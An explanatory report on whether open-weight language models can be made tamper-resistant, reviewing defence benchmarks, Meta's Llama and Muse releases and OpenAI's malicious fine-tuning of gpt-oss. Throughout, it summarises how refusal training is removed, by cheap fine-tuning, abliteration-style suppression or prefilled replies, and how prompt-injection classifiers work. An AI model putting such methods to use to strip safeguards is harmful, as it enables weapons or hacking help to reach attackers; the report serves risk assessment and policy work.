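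The models in the main comparison have up to eight billion parameters. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, based on whether an answer complies with the request and is specific and convincing. After the worst attack, every model's harmfulness score was above 0.74. The ordinary version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.88, and the TAR version scored 0.12 lower. But even before any attack, the TAR version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version.

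The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three eight-billion-parameter models. TAR reduced average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These tests concern refusals, for which the TAR team had claimed only a modest benefit, so they don't settle how well TAR prevents the recovery of dangerous knowledge.

Early tests on larger models suggest that size alone doesn't protect refusals. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, slightly above their eight-billion-parameter counterparts. But neither had a tamper-resistance defence. All the defended models in these independent tests had eight billion parameters or fewer, and the defences could be stronger, weaker or too expensive on a larger model.

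Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure what happens during an attack as well as at the end. They fine-tune eleven small models for 500 steps and test each one every 100 steps. Their measure, the tamper resistance integral (TRI), is:

> TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt

Here t is the number of steps so far and T is the length of the attack. S is the model's error rate on biosecurity questions, and C is its average accuracy on three tests of general ability. Because S and C are multiplied, a model with very poor general ability scores low even if it gets most biosecurity questions wrong.

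TAR came last in the main results with a score of 0.145, while an undefended Llama 3.1 of the same size scored 0.316. TAR scored high on the safety part, at 0.917, but ranked last because its general ability collapsed. If the collapse happens only under attack, it mainly hurts the attacker. The measure also gives higher scores to models that never had much knowledge of biology. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini scored highest, though it has no special defence against tampering. The ranking is therefore better evidence of TAR's loss of general ability than of weak security.

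### Tampering without training

Most of these tests focus on fine-tuning, but someone who runs a model on their own computer can also use attacks that require less computing. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study from ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, examines two of them. In one, the user gives the model malicious instructions and writes the start of its reply. The other suppresses refusals in the model's internal representations, much as abliteration does.

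The study covers Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into its pretraining. It reports substantial increases in harmful responses, including from models with safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Two of the three models are very small, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the most capable open-weight models. Still, a defence against fine-tuning gives little protection if the attacker doesn't need to fine-tune. The study recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

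### Why resistance is hard to establish

A developer can test only a limited number of attacks before publishing a model. Attackers choose their methods afterwards, when they have the weights and often a paper explaining the defence, and they can wait for better methods. However many attacks have failed, the next may work, and one success disproves a general claim of resistance.

Random variation between runs can also make a defence look stronger than it is. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, a developer who runs it five times has about a 33% chance of seeing only failures and concluding that the defence works. An attacker who runs it 20 times has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. These numbers are invented, but the re-tests of TAR and RepNoise found the same kind of variation.

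Across the field, tampering defences have performed much worse in outside tests than their developers claimed. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench*, found that papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Qi and colleagues point to a similar history in research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a model, where slightly adapted attacks have repeatedly broken published defences.

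A developer can make a narrower claim that is easier to test. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglary-resistant safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A model could similarly be rated for its resistance to specific kinds of fine-tuning with a set amount of computing power. But unlike a burglar, who usually has to hurry and faces one safe at a time, someone attacking a model can work in private, make unlimited copies and give everyone else a version with the safeguards removed.

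### The case for raising the attacker's costs

A defence that people can break may still be useful if breaking it takes enough effort. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR and RepNoise may make attacks harder in some cases. Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up equally unsafe.

There is some evidence that tamper resistance holds up against weak attacks. *TamperBench* limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful, then adjusted the defences to resist it. A defence called Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences.

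These results suggest that the defences could help prevent accidents. A company might fine-tune a model on customer conversations without noticing that a few are harmful, and a defence that preserved the model's refusals would help. The case for using the defences against someone who wants to remove the refusals is much weaker, because running several hundred fine-tuning steps on a small model costs little.

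To show that a defence deters deliberate misuse, researchers would need to measure the total effort and resources needed to break it, including data, skilled labour and failed attempts. The attackers should be outsiders who know how the defence works and can use any method. Researchers would then have to compare that total with what it takes to break the same model without the defence, and with what it takes to switch to an equally capable open-weight model. Even a defence that is hard to break may not stop anyone if a less protected alternative is available for free.

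## What did Meta do when it released Llama and Muse Glimmer?

Meta protected its open-weight models with refusal training, tests before release, optional filters and licence terms. Its Llama papers and model cards and its Muse Glimmer model card don't describe any training meant to resist tampering.

In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama only to researchers it had approved, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. Five months later, Meta published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted its licence.

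### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the only safety filtering Meta did on the training data was to leave out websites known to hold a lot of personal information about private individuals. Meta wanted the model to stay useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and worried that heavy filtering would erase some groups of people from the data. It also believed that a model that had seen unpleasant material would need fewer examples to learn to handle it safely. Llama 2's weights therefore kept whatever the model had learned from the web about dangerous subjects, and Meta relied on later training to govern how the model used it.

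Llama 2's later safety training had three parts. First, annotators wrote hostile prompts along with safe answers for the model to imitate. Second, they compared pairs of answers to other hostile prompts. Meta used their choices to train a separate model to score answers for safety, then used those scores to train Llama 2 to give safer replies. Third, in a step called context distillation, Meta put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of a hostile prompt, collected the more careful answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction.

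More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, tried to make the model misbehave. Meta tracked how many successful hostile prompts each person found per hour. For the smallest model, with seven billion parameters, the number fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. Testers also tested whether the model would help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues called those findings marginal. Meta held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it hadn't had time to test it enough.

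All of this concerned people typing prompts. Meta also published the base models, which had been through pretraining but not refusal training. A base model is awkward to talk to, but anyone able to fine-tune one could turn it into a chat model that had never been trained to refuse. The chat models' refusals were not hard to remove either. In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the refusals of the largest Llama 2 chat model on a single graphics processor for less than $200. This evidence was public well before Meta released Llama 3.

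The licence came with a use policy that forbade crime, weapons development and other harms. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, a condition aimed at Meta's largest competitors.

### Llama 3 and 3.1

Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024 and followed in July with Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey et al., 2024) covers both.

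Meta filtered the data more this time, removing websites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information, sites that its own safety standards ranked as harmful, and sites known for adult content. These filters worked by website, and the paper doesn't describe any effort to remove dangerous biology or chemistry. The knowledge was still there, since the ordinary eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered about 70% of the biosecurity questions correctly in the tamper-resistance experiments.

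Meta taught the model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of safe behavior and then using direct preference optimization (DPO). It measured how often the model gave a harmful answer and how often it refused a harmless request, because a model can do well on the first measure by refusing nearly everything. The training data therefore included prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer. Smaller models needed a larger share of safety data to reach a similar result.

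### The two uplift studies

Before releasing the 405-billion-parameter model, Meta ran two experiments on whether Llama 3 helped people do harm. Both measured uplift, meaning how much more people could do with the model than with existing tools, in this case the open internet.

In the cyberattack study, 62 Meta employees volunteered, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each first attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only internet access, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta counted the attack phases they completed and found no significant uplift for either group. *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that novices completed 22% more phases with the model and experts completed 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

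The finding of "no significant uplift" for novices is less reassuring than it sounds, because a study with 31 people in a group can easily miss a moderate benefit. But everyone used the model second, after some practice, which should have made the model look more helpful than it was.

In the chemical and biological study, teams of two spent six hours writing a fictitious plan for an attack, covering how they would acquire, produce, weaponise and deliver an agent. Some teams had no formal training, and others had moderate scientific or operational experience. The control teams used only the internet, while the others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Experts scored each plan on criteria such as accuracy, detail and chance of success, and used a structured procedure to reconcile their judgements.

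Meta again found no significant uplift, either in the pooled results or when it separated them by model size (70 or 405 billion parameters) or by type of scenario (chemical or biological). It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing chemical or biological attacks. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, though Meta says it ran a preliminary study to make sure the sample was large enough.

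These were good experiments for 2024, better than a multiple-choice exam because they had real people use the model. Giving the teams search and a library was also a serious attempt at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. But the published accounts don't describe a trial with a copy fine-tuned for the task, which an attacker with the weights could prepare. The result also applies only to the models tested, so it can't be extended to a much more capable model two years later.

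### Llama Guard and the other companion tools

Meta's other safeguard was software that runs alongside the model. The first piece was Llama Guard (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned to classify user prompts and model replies as safe or unsafe. It also labels unsafe text with the kind of harm involved. Companies can change the list of harms to suit their own rules.

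With Llama 3.1 Meta supplied three such tools:

- Llama Guard 3 is an updated classifier for prompts and replies. It cut harmful answers by about 65% on average in Meta's tests, at the cost of more refusals of harmless requests.
- Prompt Guard is a much smaller classifier that looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, including instructions hidden in a web page or document the model is reading.
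- Code Shield scans the computer code a model writes and flags insecure patterns before anyone uses it.

In 2025 Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues combined several of these ideas in *LlamaFirewall*, a system for agents, which are models that take actions such as browsing or running programs. It includes Code Shield, a newer version of Prompt Guard, and a component that checks an agent's reasoning for signs of hijacking. Together, Prompt Guard and the reasoning check cut successful attacks by more than 90% on AgentDojo, a standard test of hijacking.

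Code Shield and LlamaFirewall mostly protect the person running the model from insecure code or from instructions hidden by a third party, so that person has good reason to leave them on. Llama Guard, like any companion classifier, works only if the operator is willing to use it.

### The Frontier AI Framework and Llama 4

In February 2025 Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy for deciding whether a model was too dangerous to release. It covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta described catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill, and worked out what a model would have to do to bring them about. It then sorted models into three levels:

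| Risk level | What the model does | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Gives no significant uplift towards a catastrophic scenario | Release it, with suitable safeguards |
| High | Gives significant uplift but doesn't enable a whole scenario | Hold it until safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and safeguards can't fix this in the planned deployment | Stop development |

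The word "uniquely" makes the top level a test of marginal risk.

In the framework, Meta favoured open release, arguing that publishing models lets outsiders study them and find risks the company missed. It did not set the separate, stricter thresholds for open weights that Tse and colleagues later recommended. The middle row is a problem for open releases. Safeguards can lower a hosted model's risk from high to moderate and keep it there, but if the safeguard is refusal training and the weights are public, the risk may not stay moderate for long.

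Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 in two versions, with 109 and 400 billion parameters. Meta said it filtered the pretraining data, did more refusal training, and used an automated attacker called GOAT, which simulates a moderately skilled person trying to trick the model over several turns of conversation. The model card mentions expert-designed tests for chemical and biological weapons risks. Meta also tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks or find and exploit vulnerabilities, and concluded that it didn't plausibly enable a catastrophe. The card doesn't give the kind of experimental detail that the Llama 3 paper does. By then, the use policy also forbade removing the model's safety measures.

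The Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers and the Llama 4 model card do not report any test of a Llama model that Meta had deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful, though Meta may have run one privately. OpenAI published tests of this kind for gpt-oss four months after Meta released Llama 4.

### Muse Spark and the Advanced AI Scaling Framework

Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division, released it on 8 April 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would later include open models.

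The Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which succeeded the 2025 policy, governed the release. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning the danger that people can no longer reliably test or supervise an AI system. If a model reaches "high risk", Meta may deploy it only after adding safeguards and checking that the remaining risk is "moderate or lower".

In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, Meta rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that a public release would materially contribute to an attack. It rated cyber and loss-of-control risk as moderate or lower.

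Meta then lowered the chemical and biological rating with three kinds of safeguard. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, built systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored users' behavior over longer periods. The last two depend on Meta running the model. The model refused 98% of one set of biological requests and 99.4% of requests about chemical agents, but these tests covered the whole deployed system, so they don't measure how often the weights alone would refuse.

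Muse Spark's refusals sometimes failed even with its weights private. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got the model to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The test covered prohibited content in general, so it is weak evidence of how often an attacker could get help with a weapon.

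The report also compared Muse Spark with open models on what Meta calls bottlenecks, the practical difficulties that usually stop a real attacker. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on bottlenecks for chemical threats, 50.0 for biological threats and 92.0 for carrying out an operation. An unnamed open model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92.0. Meta still gave Muse Spark its high rating, so the existence of a roughly comparable open model evidently wasn't enough to justify a lower one.

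The post-safeguard rating applied to Muse Spark running inside Meta AI, the company's assistant, and did not cover the same weights running on someone else's computer. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again rated the updated model high risk before safeguards, though not for loss of control, and again reported that safeguards had lowered the remaining risk.

### Muse Glimmer

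On 10 August 2026 Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion parameters that runs on a good home computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, meaning it trained the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's behavior.

Meta's model card, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, confirms press reports that Meta inferred some of Glimmer's risk ratings from Muse Spark's, specifically those for cyber and loss of control. Muse Spark 1.0 had received "moderate or lower" in both, and Glimmer is broadly weaker, so Meta gave it the same ratings. Meta didn't consider the framework binding for Glimmer, because Glimmer is less capable than Muse Spark and so falls outside the framework's definition of "Frontier AI". Meta says it did the assessment out of prudence.

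The inference is reasonable for Glimmer as released. Meta had based Muse Spark's cyber rating mainly on the model's hacking ability being far below the danger threshold, and a weaker model should be at least as far below it. But Meta had also counted refusals and misuse monitoring in Muse Spark's favour, and it can't rely on either in a downloaded copy. Comparing the two unmodified models also doesn't show what Glimmer could do after someone fine-tuned it for hacking.

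Meta tested chemical and biological ability directly. The table gives the scores Meta published for Glimmer, two open models of similar size, and Kimi K3, a much larger open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The last column adds Muse Spark's scores from the April report. VCT covers practical problems in virology, ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and MBCT and HPCT are other biology tests. All scores are percentages.

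| Test | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| HPCT | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| VCT | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| WMDP, biology | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats because it was about as capable as rival models of similar size and weaker than larger open models on every test. This is an argument from marginal risk, and the figures support it. Someone who wants biological help from an open model can already get a better one. Meta also ran Glimmer through its bottleneck tests and again rated the risk moderate or lower.

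Distillation seems to have left most of the textbook knowledge in place, since Glimmer scores less than two points below Muse Spark on the WMDP biology questions. Glimmer is much further behind on VCT, where the questions are closer to laboratory work, so the practical gap between the two models is probably larger than the WMDP scores suggest.

Glimmer's built-in safeguards are ordinary. Meta fine-tuned it on examples of safe behavior, many of which cover agent tasks, such as asking before taking an action that can't be undone. Meta also used reinforcement learning to penalise violations of its rules and taught the model to be careful with private information. In the model card, Meta urges companies to add their own filters. It reports no test of a version fine-tuned for harm.

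Meta made Glimmer easy to fine-tune for legitimate purposes, and fine-tuning it for harmful ones takes the same hardware. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the practical minimum for parameter-efficient fine-tuning at one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Changing all the weights takes eight of these processors. People can rent such machines by the hour.

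Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that, unlike Llama's, doesn't restrict what people use the software for. The model card lists illegal use as out of scope and mentions a usage policy, but removing the model's refusals no longer breaks the licence.

### Which of Meta's safeguards survive a download

| Safeguard | Where Meta used it | After someone downloads the weights |
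|---|---|---|
| Filtering of pretraining data by website | Llama, very lightly in Llama 2 | It lasts, but left much of the dangerous science in the model |
| Refusal training | Every chat model | It lasts until someone removes it |
| Llama Guard and the other tools | Offered with Llama | They work only if the operator runs them |
| Use policy | Llama | It binds people who can be found and sued |
| Misuse detection and monitoring | Muse Spark on Meta's servers | Meta loses both |
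| Keeping the weights private | Muse Spark 1.0 and 1.1 | There is nothing to download |

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that both stays in the model after someone downloads the weights and directly addresses weapons. Attackers have repeatedly removed it, in under ten minutes in the case of Llama 3.3. This matters less than it might seem for Llama 3 and Glimmer, because Meta justified releasing them mainly with evidence that they weren't capable enough to add much danger. That argument gets harder to make as the models improve.

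### The weights of Muse Spark 1.2

In August, Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. It released them on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as the same model. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time.

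Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) briefly describes the safeguards. Meta gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry their own risks. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave a more specific reason, which is that people can modify such models and run them independently. Meta also evaluated the model under what it now calls the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and found that it met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report soon.

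The announcement doesn't explain how the model passed. Versions 1.0 and 1.1 had reached high risk before safeguards, and Meta had lowered 1.0's rating partly because it monitored users, which it can't do with downloaded copies. Perhaps Meta judged the open version less dangerous to begin with, or the renamed framework has different thresholds. Meta may also have given more weight to competing models, since Kimi K3 beats the original Muse Spark on three of the six tests above and loses on the other three. Or it may have decided that the extra safety training lowered the risk enough. That would be the weakest justification, unless the training resists tampering far better than the methods outsiders have tested. The announcement mentions neither tamper resistance nor a test of the model with its refusals removed.

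The model's size gives some protection against casual misuse, but the $4,400 abliteration of GLM-5.3 suggests that it gives little against an organised group. Meta advertises that the model runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, and PyTorch supported fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on it from the first day. Copies are already spreading beyond Meta's page, including compressed files in Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

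Zuckerberg defends this approach in *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that a balance of power is a better foundation for safety than leaving superintelligence to a few institutions. According to InfoCom's *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), he wants governments to address biological and chemical threats mostly by controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and by speeding up treatments. The same article reports that Meta was planning independent oversight of its release decisions, but the October announcement doesn't mention any outside review.

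Meta still withholds the weights of its best model, Muse Wonder, which it launched shortly before Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

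## How did OpenAI estimate the worst case for gpt-oss?

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, it fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as possible and measured what it could do. The model comes in two sizes, with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one for this test. gpt-oss was the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the release in March, but the company postponed it indefinitely in July over security concerns, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

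In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object to the common practice of judging open models by how often they refuse unsafe prompts, citing Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as examples. Refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker will modify. They instead propose malicious fine-tuning (MFT), in which the developer takes the attacker's role by training its own model to be as harmful as possible and then testing it.

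The results of a biology test OpenAI used show how much capability a model's refusals can hide. Gryphon Free Response asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20%. The released gpt-oss scores about 0% because it refuses every question, but after malicious fine-tuning it scored higher than the experts.

### The High threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningfully more help to create known biological threats than they could get without the model. In self-improvement, it means helping as much as if every OpenAI researcher had a strong mid-career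 research engineer as an assistant.

The framework calls for safeguards on highly capable models. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and could apply these safeguards because it hosted the product. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI needed to know whether someone else could train the model to reach the High threshold.

OpenAI assessed absolute risk by asking whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to High capability in biology or hacking. It assessed marginal risk by asking whether the release would significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open models. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases because it could do so little after publishing the weights.

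OpenAI didn't maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement because it judged the model to be far from High capability in that area and thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. It did test the released model and a copy with its refusals removed on software engineering and AI research tasks, and neither came close enough to High to change the assessment.

### The assumed attacker

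OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding the outputs the trainer wants), the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The release of gpt-oss gives this attacker a better model than they could train from scratch.

The computing budget alone doesn't explain that last assumption. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. That figure leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, which are probably what would stop such an attacker.

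OpenAI used the reinforcement learning system behind its commercial reasoning models, so the simulated attacker had better tools than most real attackers would. OpenAI left estimating the cost of such an attack for later.

The study also focuses on one attacker working alone. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's method, describes a case that this leaves out. A biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and publish the new weights, and someone with far less money could then start from the improved model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that harmless fine-tuning can produce dangerous abilities, but they didn't test a case like this.

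### Removing the refusals

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe prompts by rewarding it for complying with them. After OpenAI mildly adjusted the training settings, the refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI routinely makes "helpful-only" versions of its closed models in the same way for testing, so it knew when it released gpt-oss that a capable attacker could remove the model's refusal training. It had to base the case for release on what the model could do without refusals.

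### Training for biology

To improve gpt-oss's biology skills, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. The training material included public and in-house sets of biology questions, web-research tasks, and laboratory procedures in which gpt-oss had to find errors inserted by o3, another OpenAI model. OpenAI added the procedures because early experiments had shown that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at debugging them. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would have.

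OpenAI compared the result with o3, its most capable released reasoning model at the time, which it had judged to be below High. It used a helpful-only version of o3 so that refusals wouldn't lower the score. It also tested three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
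|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things people learn through practice | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a strong individual | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
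| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss passed the expert baseline on the long answers and the lower baseline on tacit knowledge. It missed both baselines for finding errors in lab procedures, even after training on that skill. Its one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and OpenAI's model card lists o3 first on the same test. The model card results are for the final release of gpt-oss instead of a near-final version.

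Much of the improvement came from removing refusals and giving the model a browser. An attacker would therefore get a good part of the benefit without assembling specialist biology data, since the original gpt-oss could already use a browser and removing its refusals is the easier part of the attack. OpenAI also tried having several copies of the model answer each question independently and taking the most common answer, but this didn't raise the scores.

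SecureBio, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. Meta later used three of them (VCT on virology, HPCT on human pathogens and MBCT on molecular biology) for Muse Glimmer. The fourth consists of questions that only a few specialists could answer. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

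SecureBio also tested the model on biological design problems and agent tasks, and had people probe it manually. It found fine-tuned gpt-oss generally better than the standard DeepSeek R1-0528 but less reliable and thorough than o3. The virology test left out questions with images because gpt-oss handles only text. This also makes the model less useful for laboratory work that requires interpreting images.

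Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through this work. OpenAI added them to its own tests and found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, but neither model went through SecureBio's four tests. Their release thus strengthened OpenAI's case on marginal risk, even though gpt-oss had not changed.

### Training for hacking

The cybersecurity training used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, practice hacking exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text. They covered subjects such as cryptography and vulnerable websites. Some were at high-school level, some were at college level, and OpenAI hadn't rated the difficulty of the rest. The model worked in a computer terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for pages containing solutions. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

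After the training, scores on professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the measurement uncertainty, and the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 in the model card's results.

OpenAI also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker must carry out a series of steps. No model completed any of them without hints. OpenAI's model card reports no success with hints either, but its paper implies that there was some. Even without hints, the ranges are simpler than a real company's network.

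Wallace and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the small gain. The original gpt-oss never refused these exercises, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either, since the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, abandoning promising approaches and misusing its tools, which had little to do with hacking knowledge. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on these general skills, so training on a few hundred practice challenges could add little.

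To bring out more ability, OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it propose several actions at each step and choose the best. Neither these methods nor simple retries raised performance by more than four points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level. This makes it less likely that OpenAI missed an easy improvement, though all the methods were modest extensions of the same basic set-up.

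### How many attempts would it take?

An attacker doesn't need a model to succeed the first time. Researchers use pass@k to measure the benefit of retrying. It is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. If a model solves a challenge in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@2 on that challenge is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

For professional challenges, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge for pass@k to reach 75%. They fitted this curve to their results:

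> pass@k = 100 · (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

- p is the estimated chance of success on each attempt.
- k is the number of attempts.
- α sets how much additional attempts are worth. At 1, every attempt counts in full. Below 1, later attempts add less and less.

If α were 0.5, for instance, 367 attempts would count as only about 19 independent ones, roughly the square root of 367. If p were 7%, the model would then have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. Wallace and colleagues don't give their fitted values of p and α, but these two values produce a result close to their total.

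They attribute the slow rise to correlation between attempts, meaning that a model that fails once tends to fail again in the same way. Differences in difficulty between challenges have the same effect, even when every attempt is independent. In one invented set of two challenges, the model has a 25.25% chance of solving each challenge per attempt. In another, it has a 50% chance on one and a 0.5% chance on the other, which gives the same average.

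| Attempts per challenge | Equal difficulty | Unequal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 49.7% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 54.8% |
| 139 | Nearly 100% | 75.1% |

The success rate passes 75% after five attempts on the first set and after 139 on the second. In the second set, the model soon solves the easy challenge, so nearly all further improvement has to come from the one it almost never solves. A professional hacking competition contains both easy and hard challenges, so the first few retries may help a lot and the next hundred very little.

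The figure of 367 is very uncertain. In the example above, with p at 7%, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the required number of attempts from about 365 to about 1,600, while raising α to 0.6 lowers it to about 140. OpenAI usually made 16 attempts per challenge, so the estimate probably lies far beyond anything it measured. The paper is also inconsistent about the target, which is 75% in the text and appendix but 50% in the graph's caption.

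Even if the number is right, the protection it offers depends on the crime. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-resourced group could make hundreds of attempts in private, for example when searching public code for vulnerabilities. Hundreds of failed attempts against a live network would be much more likely to attract attention.

### Does "below o3" mean safe to release?

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High capability level in biology or hacking, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also assessed marginal risk and found that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The original version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says these results contributed to the decision to release the model. The ICLR 2026 abstract ends instead with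 the claim that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

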